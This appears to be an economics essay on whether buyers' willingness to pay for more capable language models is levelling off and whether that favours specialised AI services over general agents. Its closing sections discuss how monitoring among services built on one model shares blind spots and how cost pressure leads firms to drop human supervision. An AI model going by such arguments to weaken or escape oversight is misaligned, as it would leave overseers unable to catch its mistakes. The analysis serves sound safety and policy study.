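*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracks daily usage on OpenRouter around three model launches. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet launched in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped immediately, while use of rival companies' models hardly changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model from Google, attracted heavy use without visibly drawing any from its competitors. Gemini 2.5 Pro did too, but its first version was free, so its launch is weak evidence of willingness to pay.

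Capability scores do not measure everything buyers care about. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning scored 60.4 percent on a coding benchmark and cost $3 per million input tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9 percent and cost $1.25, but programmers in two popular coding apps used Claude more. Fradkin suggests that Claude may be better in ways the benchmark does not measure, may work better with the apps, or may benefit from its brand.

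The limited use of open models, which anyone can download and run, is similarly puzzling. Demirer and colleagues found them almost 90 percent cheaper than proprietary models with the same score, yet open models accounted for only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. In Adner's model, a much smaller discount would be enough to win over a satisfied customer.

One explanation is that buyers trust the open models less, or that these models are worse in ways the benchmarks don't measure. Another is that the percentage discount matters less than the dollars saved. Suppose a coding task costs $2 with a proprietary model and 20 cents with an open one. The proprietary model is the better choice if it saves a programmer who earns $60 an hour two more minutes than the open one does. Customers in Adner's model divide value by price, so they would overlook this.

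Firms could also save money by sending easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to half in mid-2025, but most of them still relied on a single model for over 90 percent of their usage. A firm that uses one model for everything has to choose one that can handle its harder tasks, so it may buy more capability than most of its work needs.

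Some users also stay with the first model that could do their job. About 40 percent of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later, a higher share than among users who started later. Aubakirova and Midha argue that these models were the first to solve a particular problem for these users. Once a model has passed a customer's functional threshold, a better one may have little to offer her, but she could also stay because of the work of rebuilding software around a new model.

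### The trouble with capability scores

Whether the value of capability levels off can depend on how the scale spaces the models. Suppose a buyer would pay $100 for a model that scores 10, $180 for one that scores 20 and $240 for one that scores 30. Each point is worth $8 between 10 and 20 and $6 between 20 and 30, so her willingness to pay appears to flatten. If a different test ranks the models in the same order but scores the best one 24 instead of 30, the last four points are worth $15 each. Her willingness to pay then appears to accelerate, although she would pay the same amount for each model.

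In Zhu's study, whether the price premium for capability falls or rises over time depends on which benchmarks are used to measure capability. With all the benchmarks included, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much in the first 13-month window and 1.9 times as much in the last, which could suggest that buyers were becoming less interested in capability. But six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the scale showed signs that some models might have seen the questions in training. When Zhu removed these six, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the price ratio rose over time, from 1.3 to 1.6.

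Prices also depend on costs and competition, so neither trend measures willingness to pay directly. Still, the claim that buyers are paying less for each added unit of capability is hard to defend if choosing different benchmarks reverses it. Asking what a buyer would pay to have a particular job done avoids this problem, because the answer does not depend on how capability is measured.

### Why growth in use and revenue settles little

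OpenRouter's traffic grew from about 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion. Part of this growth came from longer requests and responses. The average input rose from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000 as users submitted more code and documents, and the average output rose from about 150 to 400. A customer who submits a whole report instead of a paragraph uses many more tokens, even if she is satisfied with her current model.

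Falling prices can have the same effect. Economists measure this with the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If it is above 1, a price cut raises total spending. Some commentators expect this of AI and call it the Jevons paradox, a term for cases where using a resource more efficiently increases its total consumption.

Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 1.11 by comparing companies that sold the same open model at different prices. With that elasticity, halving the price would raise token use by 116 percent and spending by 8 percent. But some of the extra customers would come from other sellers of the same model, so the market-wide elasticity must be lower. OpenRouter also routes many requests automatically, partly by price, which may make customers look more sensitive to price than they are. Demirer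 and colleagues conclude that cheaper tokens are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run, though they might over several years as firms find more uses.

Aubakirova and Midha report a far weaker relationship between price and usage. Across models, a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage, and they describe demand as relatively insensitive to price. This comparison mixes good, expensive models with poor, cheap ones, so it understates how much customers would respond if the price of a given model fell. When Demirer and colleagues did not account for differences between models, their estimate also dropped, to 0.55.

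Both elasticities measure how customers respond to price, so they can't show whether customers want more capability. Launches of new models are a slightly better test, because if limited capability were holding back demand, total usage should jump when a more capable model appears. In 2025, most major launches on OpenRouter caused no unusual increase in total tokens. The exception was Grok Code Fast 1, which its maker, xAI, promoted as a fast and cheap coding model and offered free for a time.

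Spending figures have the same weakness as token counts. US firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (2026). A firm could increase its spending by that 52 percent by giving the same model to 52 percent more of its staff, having the same staff use it 52 percent more, or moving the same work to a model that costs 52 percent more. Only the last would show that the firm will pay for more capability.

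Revenue can also stay flat while demand for capability grows. Suppose a customer would pay $200 for this year's model and $500 for next year's, but competition keeps the price of the best model at $100. The seller earns the same amount from her each year, although her willingness to pay has more than doubled.

A seller's revenue also comes mostly from its biggest customers. If programmers keep buying more expensive models while everyone else is content with old ones, revenue will rise even though demand has saturated for most uses.

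### Where willingness to pay seems to flatten

The evidence for saturation is strongest in everyday chat and simple text work. On OpenRouter in late 2025, the models people used for translation scored 32 on average and those for trivia 37, compared with 51 for programming. Translation customers paid an average of 17 cents per million input tokens, although much more capable models were available. Because prices in this part of the market were already so low, a better model at a similar price could still attract these customers, but they would probably pay little extra for it.

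A low price does not always mean an undemanding use. Users paid even less for legal work than for translation, at 16 cents, but paid $1.40 for search engine optimisation, which helps websites rank higher in search results. Lawyers presumably need accuracy at least as much as marketers do. The legal figure may be low because it includes large volumes of routine document processing, or because few law firms buy AI through OpenRouter.

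OpenRouter's data exclude ChatGPT's own app, but OpenAI has released some figures on its users' use of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of free users who used one on a given day had risen from under 1 percent before the launch of GPT-5 to 7 percent afterwards. Among subscribers to the Plus plan, the share had risen from 7 to 24 percent.

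The earlier figure for subscribers is more revealing. They paid a flat monthly fee, so using a reasoning model within their usage limits cost nothing extra, though the answers took longer. On a typical day, 93 percent of them did not use one. Some may not have known what the option was for, but many probably had no question that day for which a better answer was worth the wait. The later figures are harder to interpret because GPT-5 introduced automatic switching, which sent some questions to a reasoning model without the user choosing it.

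When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, then restored it for paying users within days after many complained. Some of them preferred the older model's warmer manner. In economic terms, the two models differed horizontally, and higher scores on maths or coding did not make up for the loss of that manner. The complaints don't show how large this group was, but its members clearly placed little value on more capability of the usual kind.

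In coding, willingness to pay seems to flatten task by task rather than all at once. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested five programming tasks with eleven versions of the instructions and several levels of reasoning effort. Four of the tasks had success rates at or near the maximum almost regardless of effort. The main exception was one of these four when the instructions were only the original bug report, where success rose from 47 percent at low effort to 99 percent at high effort. More structured instructions also brought it to almost 100 percent, so they could replace the extra reasoning. The fifth task had room for improvement under every version of the instructions.

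A programmer with these five tasks would pay almost nothing for a more capable system on four of them and perhaps a good deal on the fifth. If her other work includes many tasks like the fifth, she is still on the rising part of the many-task curve. Market data suggest that many programmers are in this position. On OpenRouter, they use more capable models than any other group, and many paid nearly $2 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet models when Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 15 cents. But the models they used had an average score of 51, well below the best available, so they do not buy the best model for everything.

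Programmers can also often check an agent's work easily by running tests. As the earlier arithmetic showed, this makes reliability less valuable on short tasks, because the programmer can run the agent again when a test fails. When a change affects a large system, however, tests may miss mistakes that take days to find, so a more reliable agent should sell for a much higher price.

Scientific research has more of the features that keep capability valuable. Its tasks are long, errors can go unnoticed for months, and many problems remain unsolved. Models used for science on OpenRouter had an average score of 47, the second highest after programming. However, about 80 percent of the tokens in this category concerned machine learning and AI, so the score is weak evidence of what a chemist or a historian would pay.

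A few buyers on this platform did pay very high prices for top performance. Near the end of 2025, GPT-5 Pro cost about $35 per million tokens, 18 times as much as Claude Sonnet 4. It was still new and processed only about one token for every 2,600 processed by Claude Sonnet 4. Even at the higher price, spending on it was less than 1 percent of spending on Claude Sonnet 4.

AI development is the hardest use to judge from market data, because the leading developers can use their own models without buying them. Doing so uses computing power that could have served customers. There are good reasons to expect this demand to level off last. A slightly better research assistant may help a company build its next model sooner, and in a race with close rivals, a small lead could be worth far more than the hours of work the assistant saves. If a company kept its most capable model for its own researchers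 and gave up the revenue from selling it, that would be good evidence of such demand, unless the company was holding the model back for safety reasons.

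## Would levelling demand favour specialised AI services over general agents?

A travel agency that gains nothing from a better translation will look for a cheaper one. If most AI buyers end up in this position, one might expect them to buy specialised AI services, each built for a bounded task or field, rather than pay for a general agent, which carries out many kinds of task with little step-by-step direction. This matters beyond the AI business because some researchers think a world of bounded services would be safer than one of general agents.

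### Drexler's case for services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made the most detailed case for such a world in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects AI to develop as a growing collection of services, including one that develops new services. If a customer wants something that no existing service can do, the development service builds one that can. The collection could eventually do everything a general agent could, without any single system pursuing open-ended goals.

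One of his examples is a translation service, which takes in a text, returns a translation and is then finished. Its task is narrow, even though it might draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to translate well.

Drexler argues that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or proving a theorem. They care about the quality and reliability of the service and how much time, money and effort it takes to get it. He adds that no single service needs every skill, and concludes that economic and military competition do not in themselves require general agents with goals of their own.

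On the supply side, Drexler starts from how people divide knowledge between them. One person can learn organic chemistry while another learns financial management, because neither subject depends much on the other. The manager who coordinates them needs only a small part of what each knows. Drexler expects the same of machines, and cites a 2017 translation system in which a managing component sends each sentence fragment to a few of several thousand small networks. During training, these networks came to specialise in different aspects of language without anyone assigning them a speciality. He also argues that a developer who optimises a system for one task will remove whatever the task does not need.

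Levelling demand seems to favour specialised services. While buyers still want better translations, a general agent can attract them with its greater ability. Once they are satisfied with the quality, they choose mainly by unit price. A service that only translates does not have to cover the cost of being able to design spacecraft, so it should be cheaper. If demand levelled off in one field after another, general agents would have few paying customers left.

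But the translation system is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it divided the labour internally while its users dealt with a single system. A general agent could likewise contain thousands of specialised parts and still compete with specialised services. The demand-side models concern what customers buy, which may have little to do with how engineers structure the product internally.

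### Replies from Ngo and Branwen

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo found it plausible that AI services would replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single agent that could do nearly everything better than humans. But he doubted that a collection of services could keep up with such an agent once one existed.

One of his reasons is that many tasks do not divide neatly. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, which he revised as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas and another would write the essay. He also argued that machines usually do better when they learn how to divide a task than when people specify the division.

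Suppose a job has ten steps. A general agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time, so it completes the job 82 percent of the time. Ten specialised services each get their step right 99 percent of the time, but each of the nine handoffs between them loses something important 2 percent of the time, so they complete the job only 75 percent of the time. They would beat the general agent only if each handoff failed less than about 1.1 percent of the time.

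Drexler's point about how knowledge divides partly answers this problem, since well-chosen boundaries reduce the number of handoffs. This answer works better for a chemical plant, where chemistry and finance are already separate departments, than for an essay.

Ngo also observed that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of their tasks. If many services need similar faculties, it may be cheaper to build these once, in a system that also learns new tasks quickly. Developments since 2019 support his point. When Drexler was writing, separate networks recognised faces, translated languages and played Go. A single large language model can now translate, summarise and write code, and a developer can often adapt it to a new task with a page of instructions.

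Drexler defines a service by its task rather than by how the system works inside, so a general model that a firm uses only for translation provides a translation service. This definition makes his account easier to reconcile with events but less informative about what developers will build. Ngo had already complained that the idea of a service was fuzzy.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responds to a different proposal. In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building AI as a tool that calculates and recommends, as Google Maps does, and leaving people to act.

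Branwen argues that buyers will prefer agents. A driver who asks for directions really wants to be at the destination. People who approve each action also slow the process down. By Amdahl's law, if a person accounts for a fraction *q* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make it at most 1/*q* times as fast. A trader who takes up half the time of each decision therefore limits the speedup to a factor of two, however fast the software becomes.

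People can even make the results worse. In advanced chess, where players team up with chess programs, humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Branwen writes, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The essay also gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can choose only to answer, as the tool does, and it does better when acting helps. Branwen adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act. But the proof doesn't account for cost, and an adequate tool at half the price may well be the better purchase for a satisfied customer.

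Branwen's argument is also about autonomy, and is not a reason to prefer general systems to specialised ones. A system with only one job, such as a trading program, can still act on its own.

### What levelling demand does to a specialist

A satisfied customer buys whatever is cheapest for the task, which may be a small general model. Levelling demand can even hurt a specialised service, because customers will pay a smaller premium for it when a general model already far exceeds their needs. Suppose a small general model scores 25 points in translation and a specialised service scores 50. A travel agency needs only 10 points for its hotel descriptions. By the formula for Adner's customer, with α again at 0.2, the agency would pay 27 percent more for the specialised service than for the general model. A law firm that translates contracts needs 24 points, which the general model barely provides,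 so the firm would pay 92 percent more.

A specialist that competes on quality loses much of its advantage as customers become satisfied. Levelling demand favours specialists only if they are cheaper. It doesn't make them cheaper, so the case for specialists needs a further assumption about costs.

A specialised model can be smaller than a general one and so cost less to run, but someone has to pay to build it and keep it up to date. If this costs *F*, and each job costs *g* with the general model and *s* with the specialised one, the specialised model pays for itself after

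*F* / (*g* − *s*) jobs.

If *F* is $200,000, *g* is 1 cent and *s* is 0.2 cents, breaking even takes 25 million jobs. A large social network might translate that many posts in a short time, but a travel agency will never have that much to translate.

Falling prices make specialisation harder to justify. Gundlach and colleagues' slower estimate was that the cost of a given level of performance falls to a fifth in a year. If *g* and *s* both fall this much while *F* stays the same, the specialised model has to do 125 million jobs to pay for itself, because it now saves only 0.16 cents per job, even though it is still 80 percent cheaper to run. Specialisation keeps its advantage if building the specialised model gets cheaper at the same rate, which is possible when a firm adapts an existing model instead of training one from scratch.

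Specialists can also survive if customers differ in what they want. A hospital that insists on a system that runs on its own computers and records every step might prefer a less capable product that does this, even at a higher price. This horizontal difference protects a specialist whether or not demand for capability has levelled off. But such requirements often concern the software and the contract around a model, in which case an AI laboratory could meet them by selling its general model on different terms.

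In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) question whether even humans are truly general and argue that AI should specialise rather than strive for generality. If they are right that specialisation gives better systems, this could supply the missing premise about cost or quality. But this engineering argument would apply equally if demand never levelled off.

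### Who would invade whom?

Adner's asymmetry seems to imply that general systems would take customers from specialised ones. Suppose the two attributes in his model are skill in medicine and skill in law, and that a hospital puts a weight of 0.9 on medicine while an insurance company weighs the two equally. These are the weights in Adner's disruption run. The insurance company's supplier is in the balanced position, so its general product would win the hospital's business as well.

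This result depends heavily on the choice of attributes. Suppose they are general reasoning and fit with clinical work, and that the hospital wants both equally while most other customers put a weight of 0.9 on reasoning. The medical supplier is then in the balanced position, so the model predicts that it will take over the general market. This seems very unlikely for a supply-side reason. The model assumes that both firms advance equally far, but a medical firm would struggle to match the large laboratories' progress in reasoning.

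The medicine-and-law version also has a problem when we add more fields. A firm that has travelled 40 points by advancing equally in 25 unrelated fields has gained only 8 points in each, so it would lose to a specialist in every field. A general system can invade only if progress in one field carries over to others.

Suppose specialised training buys more skill per dollar than general training. A laboratory spends $1 billion on training, and every $20 million adds a point in every field at once. A medical firm spends $50 million, and every $2 million adds a point in medicine alone. The medical firm gets ten times as much medical skill for its money, yet it ends up with 25 points, while the laboratory has 50. The laboratory can afford to spend more because it sells its AI in every field, while the medical firm earns money only from medicine.

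Benchmark scores suggest that abilities rise together. In Zhu's price study, removing six of the ten linking benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models. We would expect this if the scores share a *common factor*, meaning that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

A common factor does not prove that training a model on law improves its performance in medicine. A laboratory with a larger budget could improve both separately, and the scores would still rise together. A comparison of mostly general models would also miss a system trained only on medical records. The common factor also does not capture everything buyers care about, since many programmers chose Claude over a model with a higher coding score.

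Correlation between models' abilities is also different from overlap between customers' preferences. Even if every model that is better at medicine is also better at poetry, a hospital will still pay nothing for poetry.

But a strong common factor makes overlap less important. In Adner's isolation run, each firm kept its own segment because progress made for one segment was of little use to the other. If a laboratory that improves its model for lawyers also makes it better at medicine, it can win over hospitals even if doctors and lawyers want entirely different things. A firm that trains its model only on medical tasks could also win over lawyers, but it is less likely to improve the broad abilities they need.

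A direct test would compare the price and quality of a specialised service with those of a general model on the same work at the same date. It would also have to establish what the specialised service consists of. If the service is a general model with extra instructions and a database, outperforming the general model would show that those additions are valuable, not that specialised models are better.

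Usage in coding offers only rough evidence. Many programmers on OpenRouter paid for Claude Sonnet, a general model. The early popularity of Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model, fits the argument that specialised models win on cost, but the model was free for a period, so its popularity is weak evidence of what programmers would pay.

### Fixed costs and product tiers

In Adner, Ruiz-Aliseda and Zemsky's model, a generalist beats specialists when enough of its product's quality comes from fixed investment. Training a model is a fixed cost, and running it is a cost per use. If four fifths of quality comes from training, scalability (*f*) is 0.8. Specialists then fail under the settings used earlier if one segment values quality three times as much as the other.

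But laboratories now also improve answers by letting models reason for longer, which costs them money every time someone uses the model. If this lowers *f* to 0.4, two specialists can survive against a generalist that tries to enter the market, although a generalist that already holds the market can keep it. Two laboratories selling equally good models could therefore face very different threats from specialists, depending on how they achieved that quality.

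The model also assumes the generalist sells only one product, but AI laboratories sell several, from small, cheap models to large, expensive ones. They can train a small model to imitate a large one (*distillation*), so some of the investment in the large model also benefits the small one.

Selling models in tiers removes much of the generalist's disadvantage. A laboratory with three tiers can sell the travel agency its cheapest model and the software company its best. A specialist then gains little from some customers wanting less capability than others. To compete, it needs either lower costs than the laboratory's cheapest model or customers who want something different in kind.

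Specialists may have another opening in coding, which could be a large enough field for them to train models of their own.

### Cursor and its suppliers

Firms can also build a specialised service on top of a general model. The medical firm in the earlier example could start from the laboratory's 50 points and add its own 25. A hospital that needs 10 points would pay up to 13 percent more for this service than for the laboratory's model alone. If the laboratory's next model reaches 100 points and the medical firm builds on that instead, its service is still 25 points ahead, but the hospital would pay only 6 percent more. Levelling demand therefore reduces what the firm can charge for its specialised layer, even if it keeps its lead.

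Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) fits this arrangement. It describes systems in which one model directs specialised agents, so that even being a generalist becomes "a specialized role". Drexler pictures knowledge as a compact core of general principles surrounded by increasingly specialised domains. If he is right, many firms could share a model of the core while each adds its own domain.

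Such firms depend on their suppliers. One example is Anysphere, whose coding tool Cursor lets programmers choose between different models. Anysphere had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had combined with the AI company xAI in February, announced a deal to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares. It completed the purchase in August, according to the reporters Shah and Kalia. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules.

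On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposes a shutoff date of 12 November and rules out supplying future ones. OpenAI says it is doing this because it cannot be confident that SpaceX will respect its terms of service, given that Elon Musk's companies have broken contracts before.

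OpenAI did not cite price or quality, so the episode does not show whether programmers prefer a specialised tool or a general agent. It does show a risk that the demand-side models leave out, which is that a firm may need a competitor's permission to improve its product. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, argues that the decision turns access to models into a means of competing. IDC also notes that developers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts, so the break is only partial.

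A laboratory with its own coding tool could have a motive to cut off a rival tool's access to its model, even if the two had no dispute. Suppose it earns $20 a month from a programmer who uses its model through the rival's tool, and $60 from one who uses its own tool. Cutting off the rival pays if more than a third of those programmers move to the laboratory's tool to keep using its model. If fewer move, and the rest stay with the rival's tool and switch to another laboratory's model, the laboratory loses money. A specialised service is therefore safer when several suppliers offer models that its customers consider good enough. Levelling demand should help, because satisfied customers will accept more of the alternatives.

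In June, SpaceX said it had been training a model jointly with Cursor for several months. The model would make Cursor less dependent on outside laboratories, but Cursor's owner would then have to bear the fixed cost of training, which Cursor had previously shared with OpenAI's other customers.

The $60 billion price suggests that a specialised layer can be worth a lot, but the measure is uncertain because SpaceX paid in its own shares, which had risen from $135 to more than $200 within days of listing.

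### Breadth and autonomy

A narrow system can act on its own, and a broad one can merely answer questions.

| | Answers or recommends | Acts on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Translation service | High-frequency trading program |
| Broad | Chatbot without access to other software | General agent |

Even if levelling demand favoured narrow products, we could not infer from this whether buyers want those products to act without supervision. Drexler accepts that some services will be agents with bounded tasks. In *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026), he proposes limiting a system's authority and resources rather than its capability. Some models would draft plans and others would assess them. People would choose a plan, other systems would carry it out within set limits, and others would monitor the results. One general model could fill several of these roles.

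Willingness to pay for autonomy may level off for some buyers but not others. Suppose an employee who costs $60 an hour supervises an AI system.

| Her attention per job | Labour cost per job | Jobs she can supervise per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | $60 | 1 |
| 6 minutes | $6 | 10 |
| 36 seconds | $0.60 | 100 |

A firm with a fixed number of jobs saves $54 per job from the first improvement and $5.40 from the second, so its demand for autonomy will soon level off. A firm with unlimited jobs, each worth $20 before the worker's wages, earns $200 for each hour of her time after the first improvement and $2,000 after the second. Its demand for autonomy keeps growing because her attention limits how many jobs it can do, as in Branwen's example of the trader.

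Supervision can be worth its cost when mistakes are expensive. Suppose 1 percent of jobs go wrong and each mistake costs the firm $1,000. A six-minute review costs $6 and catches nine mistakes out of ten, which saves $9 per job on average, so the firm keeps the reviewer. If the error rate halves, the review saves only $4.50 and the firm drops it. Demand for full autonomy could therefore appear suddenly, after a long period when buyers seemed content to supervise.

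Published claims about what buyers want rest more on assertion than on measurement. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, states that laboratories are making AI more agentic because this makes business sense and their users want it. Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority over strategy, where quality matters more than speed. He argues that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Ngo replies that a chief executive who cannot improve on an AI's advice no longer serves a purpose, so the pressure for efficiency will remove the executive too.

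Drexler is probably right about what the executives would choose. But if firms without them perform better, investors can move their money to those firms, so Ngo's argument seems stronger in a competitive market.

### Would services be safer?

Drexler's safety argument is that engineers can test each service separately, keep finished products apart from the process that develops them, and use independent systems to check one another's work. But he accepts that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, that services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and that someone probably will unless others actively prevent it.

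Levelling demand would do little to bring about these safeguards, because buyers would favour low prices and supervision is often a cost they can cut. A narrow system without supervision can still do serious damage. Branwen cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that suffered heavy losses when its software went wrong, and argues that profitable firms of this kind cannot have many people in the loop.

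Building many services on a few general models also makes the services worse at catching each other's mistakes. If three services each miss 10 percent of mistakes independently, only 0.1 percent get past all three. If all three come from the same model and share a blind spot that covers 8 percent of mistakes, at least 8 percent get past all three. Drexler considers diversity among systems essential to independent checking, but the savings from shared training discourage it.

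Ngo sees a dilemma for the whole approach, because more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He is particularly concerned about the service that coordinates the others, which would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to carry out plans over long periods. He expects Drexler to reply that this service could itself consist of bounded services, in which case they would again disagree about how well such a combination would compete.

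In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler argues that the burden of proof falls mainly on those who expect capable AI to become dangerous. They must show that every sufficiently capable system becomes dangerous, while he has to show only that some designs remain under control. That is reasonable as a claim about what engineers can build, but customers may still choose a cheaper or faster design over one that keeps people in control.

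Customers will pay for control if they bear the cost of mistakes. In the earlier example, the firm kept its reviewer because each mistake cost it $1,000. If the firm bore only $200 of that and others bore the rest, the $6 review would save it $1.80 per job. The firm would drop the reviewer, even though each review still prevented $9 of harm.
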